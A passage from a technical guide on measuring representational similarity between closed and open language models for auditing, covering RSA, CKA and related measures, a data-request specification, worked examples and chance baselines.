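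Each entry is the distance in model B from an intact sentence to an altered one. Wu and Khosla correlate these distances with model A's, leaving out the entries where $i = j$. The correlation stays close to its ordinary RSA value if the alteration barely moves the sentences in model B's space, and falls if it moves them far.

Wu and Khosla used 750 sentence pairs for each of four kinds of change. Changes of logical scope, such as replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" with "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom ("The president advised the doctor" became "The doctor advised the president"), rearranging embedded clauses, or reversing the order of two sentences barely affected it. They conclude that agreement on those inputs comes largely from shared words.

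The scope result is harder to interpret because replacing "nobody" with "a person" changes the words as well as the logic, whereas swapping the president and the doctor keeps the same words. Wu and Khosla note that the gap is smallest in the first layer and grows through the middle of the network, which suggests that the words aren't the whole explanation. They also acknowledge that one change can alter several properties at once, so the test can't isolate the cause.

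Word order matters when it is severely disrupted. Paraphrasing one model's inputs lowered RSA only from 0.47 to 0.44, but scrambling their words lowered it to 0.22. In the first layer, however, agreement between scrambled and intact sentences was almost as high as agreement between intact sentences.

An auditor therefore can't conclude from a high score on ordinary sentences that two models treat a specific distinction alike. A test of whether both models separate harmful requests from harmless ones should include pairs that are similar in wording and differ mainly in harmfulness. Counterfactual RSA is also possible on a closed model. The developer runs the intact and altered sentences as one list (1,500 rows for 750 pairs), and the analyst can compute every straight-line distance needed from the resulting Gram matrix.

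### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Wu and Khosla also gave both models lists of made-up words, which have neither meaning nor sentence structure. The RSA score was still 0.31. The models' representations must have been partly similar because of something about the strings themselves, such as their length or spelling.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that similarities among the inputs can give even networks with no useful function in common a high CKA. The researchers made two such networks by separately adding heavy random noise to the weights of the same image-recognition network. On 20 images, the first layers of the two noisy networks had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the original network and a version of it retrained on similar images. Images with similar pixels had stayed close together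 in both noisy networks, so both had the same layout of images.

Their remedy is to subtract the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs can predict. If $K$ is a model's Gram matrix and $K^0$ is the same kind of table computed from the raw inputs, then

$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{ij} K^0_{ij} K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} (K^0_{ij})^2}$$

The coefficient $\hat\alpha$ minimizes the remainder. Cui and colleagues do this for both models, remove any negative eigenvalues, and compute CKA on what is left. The CKA score fell to 0.43 for the ruined pair and 0.72 for the related pair, which is the expected order.

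The correction helped most in early layers, where activations still resemble the input. It also helped in a text experiment where Cui and colleagues retrained a multilingual model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. They expected the model to change more when the new language was less like English. Ordinary CKA did not show this, as the rank correlation between language similarity and model similarity was −0.36. With the correction, it was 0.92, though on only four languages.

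This correction suits closed models because the analyst can compute $K^0$ from the texts alone and apply it to whatever Gram matrix the developer returns. Choosing $K^0$ is difficult, however, because text has no starting point as obvious as the pixel values of an image. The analyst could count the words that two sentences share or compare their lengths. Subtracting word overlap may also remove some genuine similarity, since sentences with the same words often have similar meanings. It is sensible to report the score both with and without the correction.

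Clusters can produce high scores in a similar way. Suppose half of 1,000 sentences are about cooking and half about finance. Suppose also that, in both models, topic accounts for half of each activation's squared distance from the average, and the rest is random variation that is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions and unrelated between the models. If the topic part contributes 1 or −1 to each of the million entries in a model's centered Gram matrix, the random part adds about 1 to each of the 1,000 diagonal entries and only a few hundredths to the others. CKA is then above 0.99, even though the two models' activations share only the split between cooking and finance.

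Near-duplicates do the same on a smaller scale, because almost any model will represent two nearly identical sentences similarly. They also make the set effectively smaller than its row count. Wu and Khosla rejected near-duplicate anchors. In most classes where meaning or context stayed fixed, they also required at least 12 different three-word openings among the 50 neighbors.

Some ready-made sets avoid some of these problems. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026), Wu and Khosla use 1,000 six-word English sentences that Greta Tuckute and colleagues chose for diversity, 534 for their range of meanings and 466 from genres such as news and transcribed speech. Wu and Khosla found lower agreement on these sentences than on sentences from the web, perhaps partly because these are all the same length, though the two collections also differ in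 other ways.

### A specification for a private run

The analyst can use the following instructions to request Gram matrices from a developer, and would follow the same instructions for the open model. The analyst should first test them on two open models to find ambiguities.

1. **Inputs.** Use the attached file of $n$ English sentences, each with a number and ending in a full stop. Confirm the file's checksum. Don't reorder, correct, shorten or drop any sentence. The file includes 20 sentences twice, at positions that only the analyst knows.
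2. **Model.** Use one fixed version of the model for the whole run. State its identifier, its numerical precision, and whether the public service used the same weights on that date.
3. **Context.** Process each sentence separately as bare text, with only the start marker that the tokenizer normally adds. Use no system prompt, chat template or tools, and generate no text.
4. **Chat run.** Repeat the run with each sentence as a user message in the standard chat template and an empty system prompt. Describe any text that the template adds.
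5. **Layers.** Record the residual stream after the layers closest to 25, 50 and 75 percent of the model's depth, and after the second-to-last layer. The total number of layers can stay private.
6. **Vectors.** For each layer, compute one matrix from the token containing the sentence's final full stop and another from the average over the sentence's own tokens. Exclude start markers and template text. Where the file lists a character span, also average over all tokens that overlap it.
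7. **Output.** Without centering or rescaling the vectors, multiply each representation matrix by its transpose. Return the $n$ by $n$ results in 32-bit precision or better, with rows in file order.
8. **Exceptions.** List any input that failed or that a filter altered, and leave its row blank.

The analyst uses the repeated sentences to check the run. Both copies of a sentence should have the same row in the Gram matrix, apart from rounding. If the rows differ by more than that, the developer may have changed the order, the context or the model partway through. Before computing any score, the analyst deletes the second copies and the corresponding rows of the open model's matrix.

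## Choosing and computing a similarity measure

After deleting the duplicates, the analyst has two tables covering the same sentences and needs a formula to turn them into a similarity score. The choice of formula can change this score a lot. In the small example below, standard formulas give 0.71, 0.38 and 0 for the same pair of models.

Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) divide most similarity measures into those that compare tables of relations between inputs and those that fit a mapping between the two models' activations and score the fit. In the formulas below, $X_A$ is model A's representation matrix with the average activation subtracted from every row, $d_A$ is its width, and $K_A = X_A X_A^{\top}$ is its centered Gram matrix. $X_B$, $d_B$ and $K_B$ are defined the same way for model B.

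### Measures that compare relations

RSA correlates the two models' dissimilarity matrices, $D^A$ and $D^B$, counting each pair of inputs once:

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}\big(D^A_{ij},\, D^B_{ij}\big)_{i<j}$$

The analyst has to choose both a distance and a type of correlation. Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the distances, while Spearman correlation uses only their rank order. These choices don't always change the findings. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* compares brain regions with model layers using correlation distance and Pearson correlation, and reports consistent results with Spearman correlation and with CKA.

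Linear CKA has a second form that uses the columns of the two matrices in place of the Gram matrices:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X_A^{\top}X_B\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_A^{\top}X_A\rVert_F\;\lVert X_B^{\top}X_B\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert M\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between every column of A and every column of B, up to a constant that cancels. This formula gives the same result as the one with Gram matrices, but its matrices have $d$ rows instead of $n$, so it takes less computation when there are many inputs.

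Kernel CKA replaces the inner product with another measure of closeness. The usual choice is the RBF kernel:

$$k(x_i,x_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The RBF kernel equals 1 for two identical activations and falls toward 0 as they move apart. For each model, the analyst computes this value for every pair of the $n$ inputs to fill an $n$ by $n$ table, then centers both models' tables and applies the Gram-matrix formula for CKA. The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how quickly the value falls, and with a small $\sigma$, only close neighbors affect the score. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ as a fraction of the median distance between activations. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that CKA scores varied slightly more between samples of images with a narrow kernel than with a linear one, even though the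 narrow kernel's samples were three times as large.

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap depends only on which inputs are close. If $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs nearest to input $i$ in model A, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\rvert}{k}$$

Similar names can refer to different calculations. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines mutual nearest neighbors as a pair of points, one from each model, that are each among the other's nearest neighbors. Finding them requires a distance between the two models' activations, so the activations must first be mapped into a common space. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for CKNNA, a hybrid measure that computes CKA using only the pairs of inputs that are mutual neighbors in both models.

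### Measures that fit a mapping

Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating one model's activations to match the other's as closely as possible. The analyst adds columns of zeros to the narrower matrix so that the widths match, and then solves

$$\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert X_A-X_BQ\rVert_F^2=\lVert X_A\rVert_F^2+\lVert X_B\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X_A^{\top}X_B\rVert_*$$

where $\lVert M\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $M$. No search is necessary. If $U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition of $X_B^{\top}X_A$, the best rotation is $Q=UV^{\top}$. Dividing each matrix by its own $\lVert X\rVert_F$ beforehand removes differences in overall scale, and $\lVert X_A^{\top}X_B\rVert_*$ is then a similarity score from 0 to 1.

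Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of A's columns and a weighted sum of B's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for the next such pair, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until one model has no directions left. A common summary is the average squared correlation,

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2=\frac{\lVert U_A^{\top}U_B\rVert_F^2}{p}$$

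The columns of $U_A$ are the eigenvectors of $K_A$ with nonzero eigenvalues, $U_B$ is defined the same way for model B, and $p$ is the smaller of their two column counts. A variant called SVCCA first discards the directions in which each model's representations vary least.

Linear predictivity is the share of one model's variation that a linear regression on the other can reproduce. To predict A from B,

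$$R^2_{B\to A}=1-\frac{\min_W\lVert X_A-X_BW\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_A\rVert_F^2}=\frac{\lVert U_B^{\top}X_A\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_A\rVert_F^2}$$

Predicting B from A usually gives a different number than predicting A from B. The formula calculates the regression's error on the inputs used to fit it, so the analyst should fit $W$ on some inputs and measure the error on others.

Soft matching is stricter than any of these because it pairs individual neurons. It correlates every column of A with every column of B, then finds the matching with the highest average correlation. When the widths differ, a column can split its weight across several columns of the other matrix.

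| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | Can the widths differ? | Is an $n$ by $n$ matrix enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA on straight-line distances | Shift, rotation, overall scaling; with Spearman, anything that keeps the distances in order | Yes | Yes |
| Linear CKA | Shift, rotation, overall scaling | Yes | Yes |
| RBF CKA | The same, if $\sigma$ is a fraction of the median distance | Yes | Yes |
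| Nearest-neighbor overlap | Anything that keeps each input's $k$ nearest neighbors | Yes | Yes |
| Procrustes | Shift, rotation; overall scaling if both matrices have unit size | Yes, with added zeros | Yes, after factoring |
| CCA | Shift, any invertible linear map of either model | Yes | Yes, after factoring |
| Linear predictivity | Shift; any invertible linear map of the predictor; rotation and overall scaling of the target | Yes | Yes, after factoring |
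| Soft matching | Reordering columns; shifting or positively rescaling each one | Yes | No |

A developer's Gram matrix is therefore enough to compute every measure here except soft matching. For Procrustes distance, CCA and regression, the analyst factors the matrix and uses the resulting coordinates in place of the activations. Williams (2025) notes in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that Procrustes distance also has an equivalent, Bures similarity, which works directly on the Gram matrices.

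### Why ignoring every linear map is a problem

Multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the inverse of that matrix leaves the next layer with the same information. This change doesn't affect CCA but can lower CKA, which might seem to favor measures that ignore as many changes as possible.

Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives no information once the width $d$ reaches the number of inputs $n$. Suppose models A and B have the same width, and each model's $n$ activations are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. We can stack A's activations as the rows of a matrix and, if $d$ is greater than $n$, add further independent rows to make a square matrix $X'$. We build $Y'$ from B's activations in the same way. Both matrices are invertible,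 so $M = X'^{-1}Y'$ is too, and multiplying A's activations by $M$ gives exactly B's. A measure unaffected by $M$ must therefore give A and B the same score against any third model, even if B's activations are random numbers.

With 1,000 sentences and two models of width 4,096, CCA will normally be 1 regardless of the models, and regression will fit perfectly on the sentences used to fit it. Using slightly more sentences than columns doesn't solve the problem. With 5,000 sentences, the average squared canonical correlation between two unrelated sets of random activations would still be about 0.82.

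A similarity measure unaffected by both rotation and the separate stretching of each column is unaffected by any invertible linear map, because every such map is a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation.

Kornblith and colleagues tested several measures on ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was the corresponding one. Linear CKA was right 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 45.4 percent for linear regression and 15.1 percent for the best version of CCA.

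The ranking was different for transformers. The test compared the encoders of ten translation models on 75,804 tokens, a number far larger than the models' width. In activations taken after the residual connection, CCA identified the right layer 95.2 percent of the time, linear CKA 73.6 percent, and RBF CKA with $\sigma$ at 0.4 times the median distance 98.1 percent. These were small models from 2019, but the result is a reason not to assume linear CKA is best for every comparison of residual streams.

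### Four inputs and several scores

Suppose model A places four inputs at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Model B has width one and places them at 1, −1, 0 and 0. Model B separates inputs 1 and 2 just as A does but gives inputs 3 and 4 the same activation. Both models already have an average activation of zero, so their Gram matrices need no centering:

$$K_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad K_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

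For CKA, multiply the matching entries and add them up, which gives 4. The squared entries add up to 8 in $K_A$ and 4 in $K_B$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{4}{\sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{4}}\approx 0.71$$

For RSA, list the squared distances and their ranks. Tied distances share the average of their ranks.

| Pair of inputs | Squared distance in A | Squared distance in B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
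| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 0 | 5.5 | 1 |

The average squared distance is 2.67 in A and 1.33 in B. Subtract these averages, multiply the results pair by pair, and add them up. The pair 1 and 2 contributes 3.56, the four middle pairs contribute 0.89 together, and the pair 3 and 4 contributes −1.78, for a total of 2.67. The squared deviations add up to 5.33 in A and 9.33 in B, so the Pearson correlation is

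$$\frac{2.67}{\sqrt{5.33\times 9.33}}\approx 0.38$$

Spearman correlation uses the same calculation on the ranks, whose average is 3.5. The pair 1 and 2 contributes 2 × 2.5 = 5, the middle pairs contribute nothing because B ranks them at the average, and the pair 3 and 4 contributes 2 × (−2.5) = −5. The total is 0, so the correlation is 0.

CKA is fairly high because everything in B's table also appears in A's. What B's table lacks lowers the score, but no entry counts as a contradiction. In RSA, the pair 3 and 4 counts as a contradiction because it is among the farthest pairs in A but the closest in B. Pearson correlation on the squared distances gives more weight to the agreement on inputs 1 and 2 because their squared distance in B is far above the average. Using ranks removes that extra weight, so the agreement and disagreement cancel exactly and the correlation is 0. Pearson correlation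 on the plain distances is also 0, so squaring the distances affects the result too.

The measures that fit a mapping add to the spread:

| Measure | Score in the example |
|---|---|
| CCA | 1 |
| Linear predictivity, A to B | 1 |
| Linear predictivity, B to A | 0.5 |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap, $k=2$ | 0.75 |
| Procrustes similarity, both matrices scaled to unit size | 0.71 |
| Linear CKA | 0.71 |
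| RSA, Pearson on squared distances | 0.38 |
| RSA, Spearman | 0 |

CCA is 1 because B's only direction is also present in A. The two regression scores show that A has extra information, since A predicts B perfectly but B recovers only half of A's variation. The neighbor overlap of 0.75 is only slightly above chance, because two random choices of two neighbors from the three available would agree on two-thirds on average.

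### How centering makes RSA and CKA the same

Williams shows that RSA and CKA differ because of centering, not because one uses distances and the other inner products. Each squared distance is $D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$, where $K$ is the Gram matrix. Centering the rows and columns of $D$ removes the first two terms, which are constant along a row or down a column, and leaves −2 times the centered Gram matrix. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centered Gram matrices, treated as long vectors, and multiplying both by −2 doesn't change that angle. RSA therefore equals linear CKA when the tables of squared distances are centered and compared with the cosine.

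In the four-input example, centering A's squared distances changes the entry for inputs 1 and 2 from 4 to 2, and the entry for inputs 1 and 3 from 2 to 0. The centered values are −2 times the corresponding entries of $K_A$. The same is true for B, so the cosine is again 0.71. Without centering, the cosine is 0.77.

Ordinary RSA with Pearson correlation also subtracts an average, but only a single one over all off-diagonal pairs. Subtracting it can't remove the effect of one input being far from all the others, so ordinary RSA doesn't match CKA. The equivalence also doesn't cover RSA with Spearman correlation.

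Williams gives an example with three inputs in which CKA is 0 but the uncentered cosine is about one-third. Distances are never negative, so two tables of distances always overlap to some extent, which inflates the uncentered cosine. He considers this inflation arguably undesirable but leaves open whether RSA should always include centering. The equivalence extends to RBF CKA, which matches a form of centered RSA that preserves small distances and flattens large ones.

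### Outliers and dominant directions

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, show that one input can determine the score. Start with two identical copies of a representation and move a single activation $\hat x$ in one copy farther and farther away. Linear CKA between the copies approaches

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

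The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the original covariance matrix, and $D$ estimates the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. With 1,000 sentences, an outlier whose original length was typical, and a $D$ of 100, the limit is 0.01, even though the other 999 activations are identical in the two copies.

If the same sentence lies extremely far from the rest in both models, however, it accounts for most of both Gram matrices and CKA approaches 1. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant data points.

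They also prove that shifting the representations of a whole group of inputs can lower CKA without affecting the next layer. Suppose one copy of a model has its representations of all harmful requests shifted in a direction that the next layer's weights ignore. The next layer computes the same thing as before, and the boundary between harmful and harmless requests can stay exactly where it was, but CKA can still fall sharply. In further experiments, they trained networks to raise or lower CKA with little effect on behavior. A score from a developer with an interest in the result may therefore be misleading.

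Directions of high variance are a related problem. Written in terms of the eigenvalues $\lambda$ and eigenvectors $u$ of the two centered Gram matrices, CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda^A_i\lambda^B_j\,(u^A_i\cdot u^B_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda^A_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda^B_j)^2}}$$

Without the eigenvalues, CKA's numerator would be the sum that CCA averages. CCA gives every direction the same weight, including those that are mostly noise, while CKA weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Suppose a model's activations have one direction with eigenvalue 100 and 99 directions with eigenvalue 1. Deleting the 99 small directions removes about half of the total variation, but CKA between the original and reduced activations is still 0.995. Davari and colleagues cite experiments in which removing low-variance directions clearly reduced the accuracy of probes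 but barely changed CKA. An auditor using CKA could therefore fail to notice that a model lacks a distinction they care about, if that distinction accounts for little of the variance.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, reports a striking case with two open language models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base. He compared the trained models, then replaced their weights with random ones and compared them again. These are the scores for the middle layers:

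| Measure | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.013 to 0.015 | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap | 0.18 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.06 |

Training made the models far less alike by CKA and Procrustes but more alike by neighbor overlap. He attributes the reversal to a few columns with extremely large values in the trained models, but the table alone doesn't establish that. He had already left out the first token of each text in models that read left to right, because its huge activation made almost any two words look identical after averaging. Random networks can also score high because they preserve similarities among the inputs, as Cui and colleagues found with noisy image networks. The table covers one pair of models and 24 pairs of concepts, too few for the exact values to mean much.

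The analyst can check for these problems without seeing the activations. Each diagonal entry of the centered Gram matrix is one input's squared distance from the average, which makes an outlier easy to find. The eigenvalues show whether one direction dominates. The analyst can then remove the input or direction from both tables, center them again, and report the scores before and after removal. An outlier matters less in Spearman RSA because one sentence in 1,000 affects only 999 of the 499,500 distances. Using ranks helps less with a dominant direction, because it can determine the order of most distances.

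### Features that share directions

Two models can also score low even when they represent the same features. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving features overlapping directions. This can work if only a few features are active at once. The same features could then overlap in different ways in two models.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, work out how superposition affects soft matching. If each neuron in model A responds to one feature, while each neuron in model B mixes three features equally, the best match between a neuron in A and one in B has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.58, even though both models contain the same features.

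They then trained pairs of small networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons, starting each network in a pair from different random weights. The two networks in a pair did arrange their shared features differently. To separate the features, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each network. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a longer list of candidate features. Comparing these entries instead of the neurons raised the soft-matching score substantially for networks with 16 and 32 neurons, but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because the two networks had stored different features.

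Longon and colleagues study measures that fit a mapping. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, extend the argument to RSA and CKA. They assume that the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that each activation is a sum of feature directions. Let $G_A$ be the table of inner products between model A's feature directions. With many inputs, linear CKA is then approximately

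$$\frac{\sum_{ij}(G_A)_{ij}(G_B)_{ij}}{\lVert G_A\rVert_F\,\lVert G_B\rVert_F}$$

Two models can represent the same features and still have a CKA below 1 if they arrange those features differently. Suppose two models of width two both represent cats, cars and rain. Model A puts cats and cars at right angles, with rain halfway between them. Model B puts cats and rain at right angles, with cars halfway between them. Two directions at 45 degrees have an inner product of about 0.71. Cars and rain are the only pair that overlaps in both models, so the numerator of CKA is 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The squared inner products in each model add up to 5, so CKA is 4/5, or 0.8.

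The effect grows as more features share the space. Liu and colleagues show that if both models' feature directions are random, the score is roughly the width divided by the sum of the width and the number of features. With 10,000 features and a width of 1,000, the score is about 0.09. In simulations, pairs of models that shared only some of their features could score higher than pairs that shared all of them but packed them more tightly.

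Random directions are close to a worst case, and real models trained on similar text may well pack their features similarly. The evidence from real networks is also weaker than the theory. Liu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on pairs of vision models and found that one model's features usually predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But they trained the two autoencoders jointly to reconstruct the activations of each other's models, so part of the gain may come from this joint training.

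A developer's Gram matrix won't help much here, because a sparse autoencoder normally needs far more activations than a few thousand sentences provide. Autoencoders trained separately on the same data can also learn different features. So for most closed models, researchers can't tell from a low CKA score whether the two models represent different things or the same things in different arrangements.

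### Matching the measure to the question

Linear CKA is a reasonable starting point for testing whether a closed and an open model have the same overall geometry. It works when the width exceeds the number of inputs, but the score then tends to be too high, so a debiased version is better. Spearman RSA is useful alongside CKA because it depends much less on a few extreme sentences. If CKA is high and Spearman RSA is low, the analyst should look for an outlier, or for a group of inputs that only one model separates, as in the four-input example.

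Nearest-neighbor overlap suits questions about fine distinctions, such as whether both models represent the same requests as close variants of each other. Lu and colleagues recommend neighbor-based measures for local structure. The score depends on the number of neighbors, $k$, so the analyst should fix $k$ before seeing the results or report scores for several values. Versions of RSA that give nearby inputs more weight are an alternative.

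An auditor who wants to know whether information in the open model is also available in the closed one should use linear predictivity in both directions, tested on held-out inputs, with many more inputs than the model's representation has columns. CKA gives a less direct answer. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* shows that CKA and CCA measure how well the best linear readouts from two models agree on average over many possible tasks. That average can be high even if the readouts differ on the task the auditor cares about, so a probe for that task is a better test.

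Procrustes distance is the natural choice when the analyst wants to use the rotation itself, for instance to map a direction found in the open model into the closed one. This requires the closed model's activations, because a Gram matrix doesn't determine their orientation. Soft matching also requires the activations, and is worth using only for questions about individual neurons. CCA is hard to recommend when the activations have thousands of dimensions, unless the analyst has tens of thousands of inputs or first reduces both models' activations to a few dozen directions.

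Different measures use different scales, so a CKA of 0.6 and an overlap of 0.3 don't show that two models agree more on broad layout than on neighbors. The analyst first has to find out what each measure gives for unrelated models, for example by shuffling the rows of one table.

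## How many inputs a comparison needs

The toy models A and B have a CKA of 1 on the sentences about the cat, the dog and interest rates, but three sentences are too few for that score to show much. Model B's rows can be put in six orders, which give scores of 1, 0.95, 0.53, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.17, so matching the sentences at random would give 0.55 on average. This chance baseline falls as the number of inputs grows, but for ordinary CKA it can still be high with a thousand inputs.

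### Why unrelated models get a positive score

Suppose both models have width $d$, and every entry in both representation matrices is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The two models' representations are then unrelated. Centering barely matters when $n$ is large, so the derivation leaves it out.

A diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is a sum of $d$ squares, so it is about $d$. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of $d$ products with random signs, so it averages 0, and its square averages $d$.

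In the numerator of CKA, the $n$ products of matching diagonal entries are each about $d^2$, while the off-diagonal products are as often negative as positive and cancel on average. That leaves $nd^2$. In the denominator, the squared entries of each matrix add up to about $nd^2$ from the diagonal and $n^2d$ from everything else. The expected score is therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

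The chance baseline depends only on $d/n$, the ratio of the model's width to the number of inputs. For models of width 4,096, the baseline is 0.80 with 1,024 inputs and still 0.09 with 40,960. If a developer keeps $n$ below the model's width to avoid revealing that width, the baseline for activations like these would be above 0.5.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) get the same numerator from the columns. In a sample of $n$ inputs, two unrelated columns have a squared covariance of $1/(n-1)$ on average, because chance correlations are never exactly zero. Two models of width 4,096 have almost 17 million pairs of columns, so these small amounts add up.

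Ordinary CKA also overestimates the similarity of partly similar models. If $c$ is the chance baseline, the same calculation gives an expected score of about $c+(1-c)\,\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{true}}$, where $\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{true}}$ is the score with unlimited inputs. With a true CKA of 0.25, width 4,096 and 1,024 inputs, the result is 0.85, close to the 0.80 for unrelated models. Gröger and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of inputs, the score of two partly similar models approaches 1 as the width grows.

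### Effective dimension

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the width usually overstates the problem. The effective dimension, $\gamma$, which appeared as $D$ in Davari and colleagues' outlier formula, is a better guide. It is the square of the sum of the covariance eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, divided by the sum of their squares, so directions along which the activations vary more count for more.

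With $d$ equal eigenvalues, $\gamma$ is $d$. With one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 1, it is only 3.9.

To put $\gamma$ into the derivation, replace the diagonal entries by $\sum_i\lambda_i$ and the average squared off-diagonal entry by $\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. For two unrelated models with the same effective dimension, the chance baseline becomes

$$\frac{\gamma}{n+\gamma-1}$$

If the effective dimensions differ, the baseline is the geometric mean of the values this formula gives for each model. The formula assumes that all activations are about equally far from the average, so it is only a rough guide when there are outliers.

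| Inputs | CKA, $\gamma$ = 4,096 | CKA, $\gamma$ = 500 | CKA, $\gamma$ = 50 | Neighbor overlap, $k$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 16,384 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0006 |
| 40,960 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

An effective dimension calculated from a small sample is too low. With 1,024 inputs, activations that vary equally in 4,096 directions appear to have an effective dimension of about 819. An approximate correction replaces the sample value $\hat\gamma$ with $\hat\gamma(n-1)/(n-\hat\gamma)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs.

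Differences in effective dimension may also help explain why Cárdenas Piepereit found a much higher CKA between two models with random weights than between their trained versions. Random weights can spread activations over many directions, which raises the chance baseline, while a few columns with huge values bring the effective dimension close to 1.

### Neighbor overlap and RSA

Width doesn't affect the chance baseline of mutual nearest-neighbor overlap. For each input, model A picks $k$ neighbors from the other $n-1$ inputs. If model B is unrelated, each of its $k$ picks is also one of A's with probability $k/(n-1)$, so the expected overlap is

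$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

For 10 neighbors and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

Overlap scores from different set sizes aren't comparable, even with a low baseline. If $k$ stays at 10 while $n$ grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the ten nearest neighbors are much closer to each input, so the score depends on finer distinctions. Two related models may then agree less often. Analysts comparing overlap scores should keep both $k$ and $n$ the same.

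RSA's chance baseline is near zero because correlation subtracts the average distance. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with unrelated random matrices, where RSA didn't rise with width but ordinary CKA did. A small stimulus set therefore makes an RSA score imprecise but doesn't inflate it.

### Removing the bias from CKA

The chance baseline of CKA comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. Every input resembles itself in every model, so the diagonal entries are always positive and always seem to agree. Debiased CKA leaves them out:

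1. Replace the diagonal of the closed model's Gram matrix with zeros. Call the result $R$.
2. Center $R$ with the formula below, but leave the diagonal at zero.
3. Do the same with the open model's Gram matrix.
4. Put the two centered tables into the ordinary CKA formula.

The centering formula for an off-diagonal entry is

$$\tilde R_{ij}=R_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}R_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k}R_{kj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l}R_{kl}$$

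Ordinary centering divides by $n$ and $n^2$ instead. The new divisors make every row add up to zero while the diagonal stays empty.

In the earlier four-input example, model A's table after step 1 has −1 for the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 and 0 elsewhere, while model B's has −1 only for the pair 1–2. Centering changes A's entries to −2/3 for the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 and 1/3 for the other four pairs. B's entries become −1/3 and 1/6 in the same places. B's centered table is exactly half of A's, so debiased CKA is 1, compared with 0.71 for ordinary CKA.

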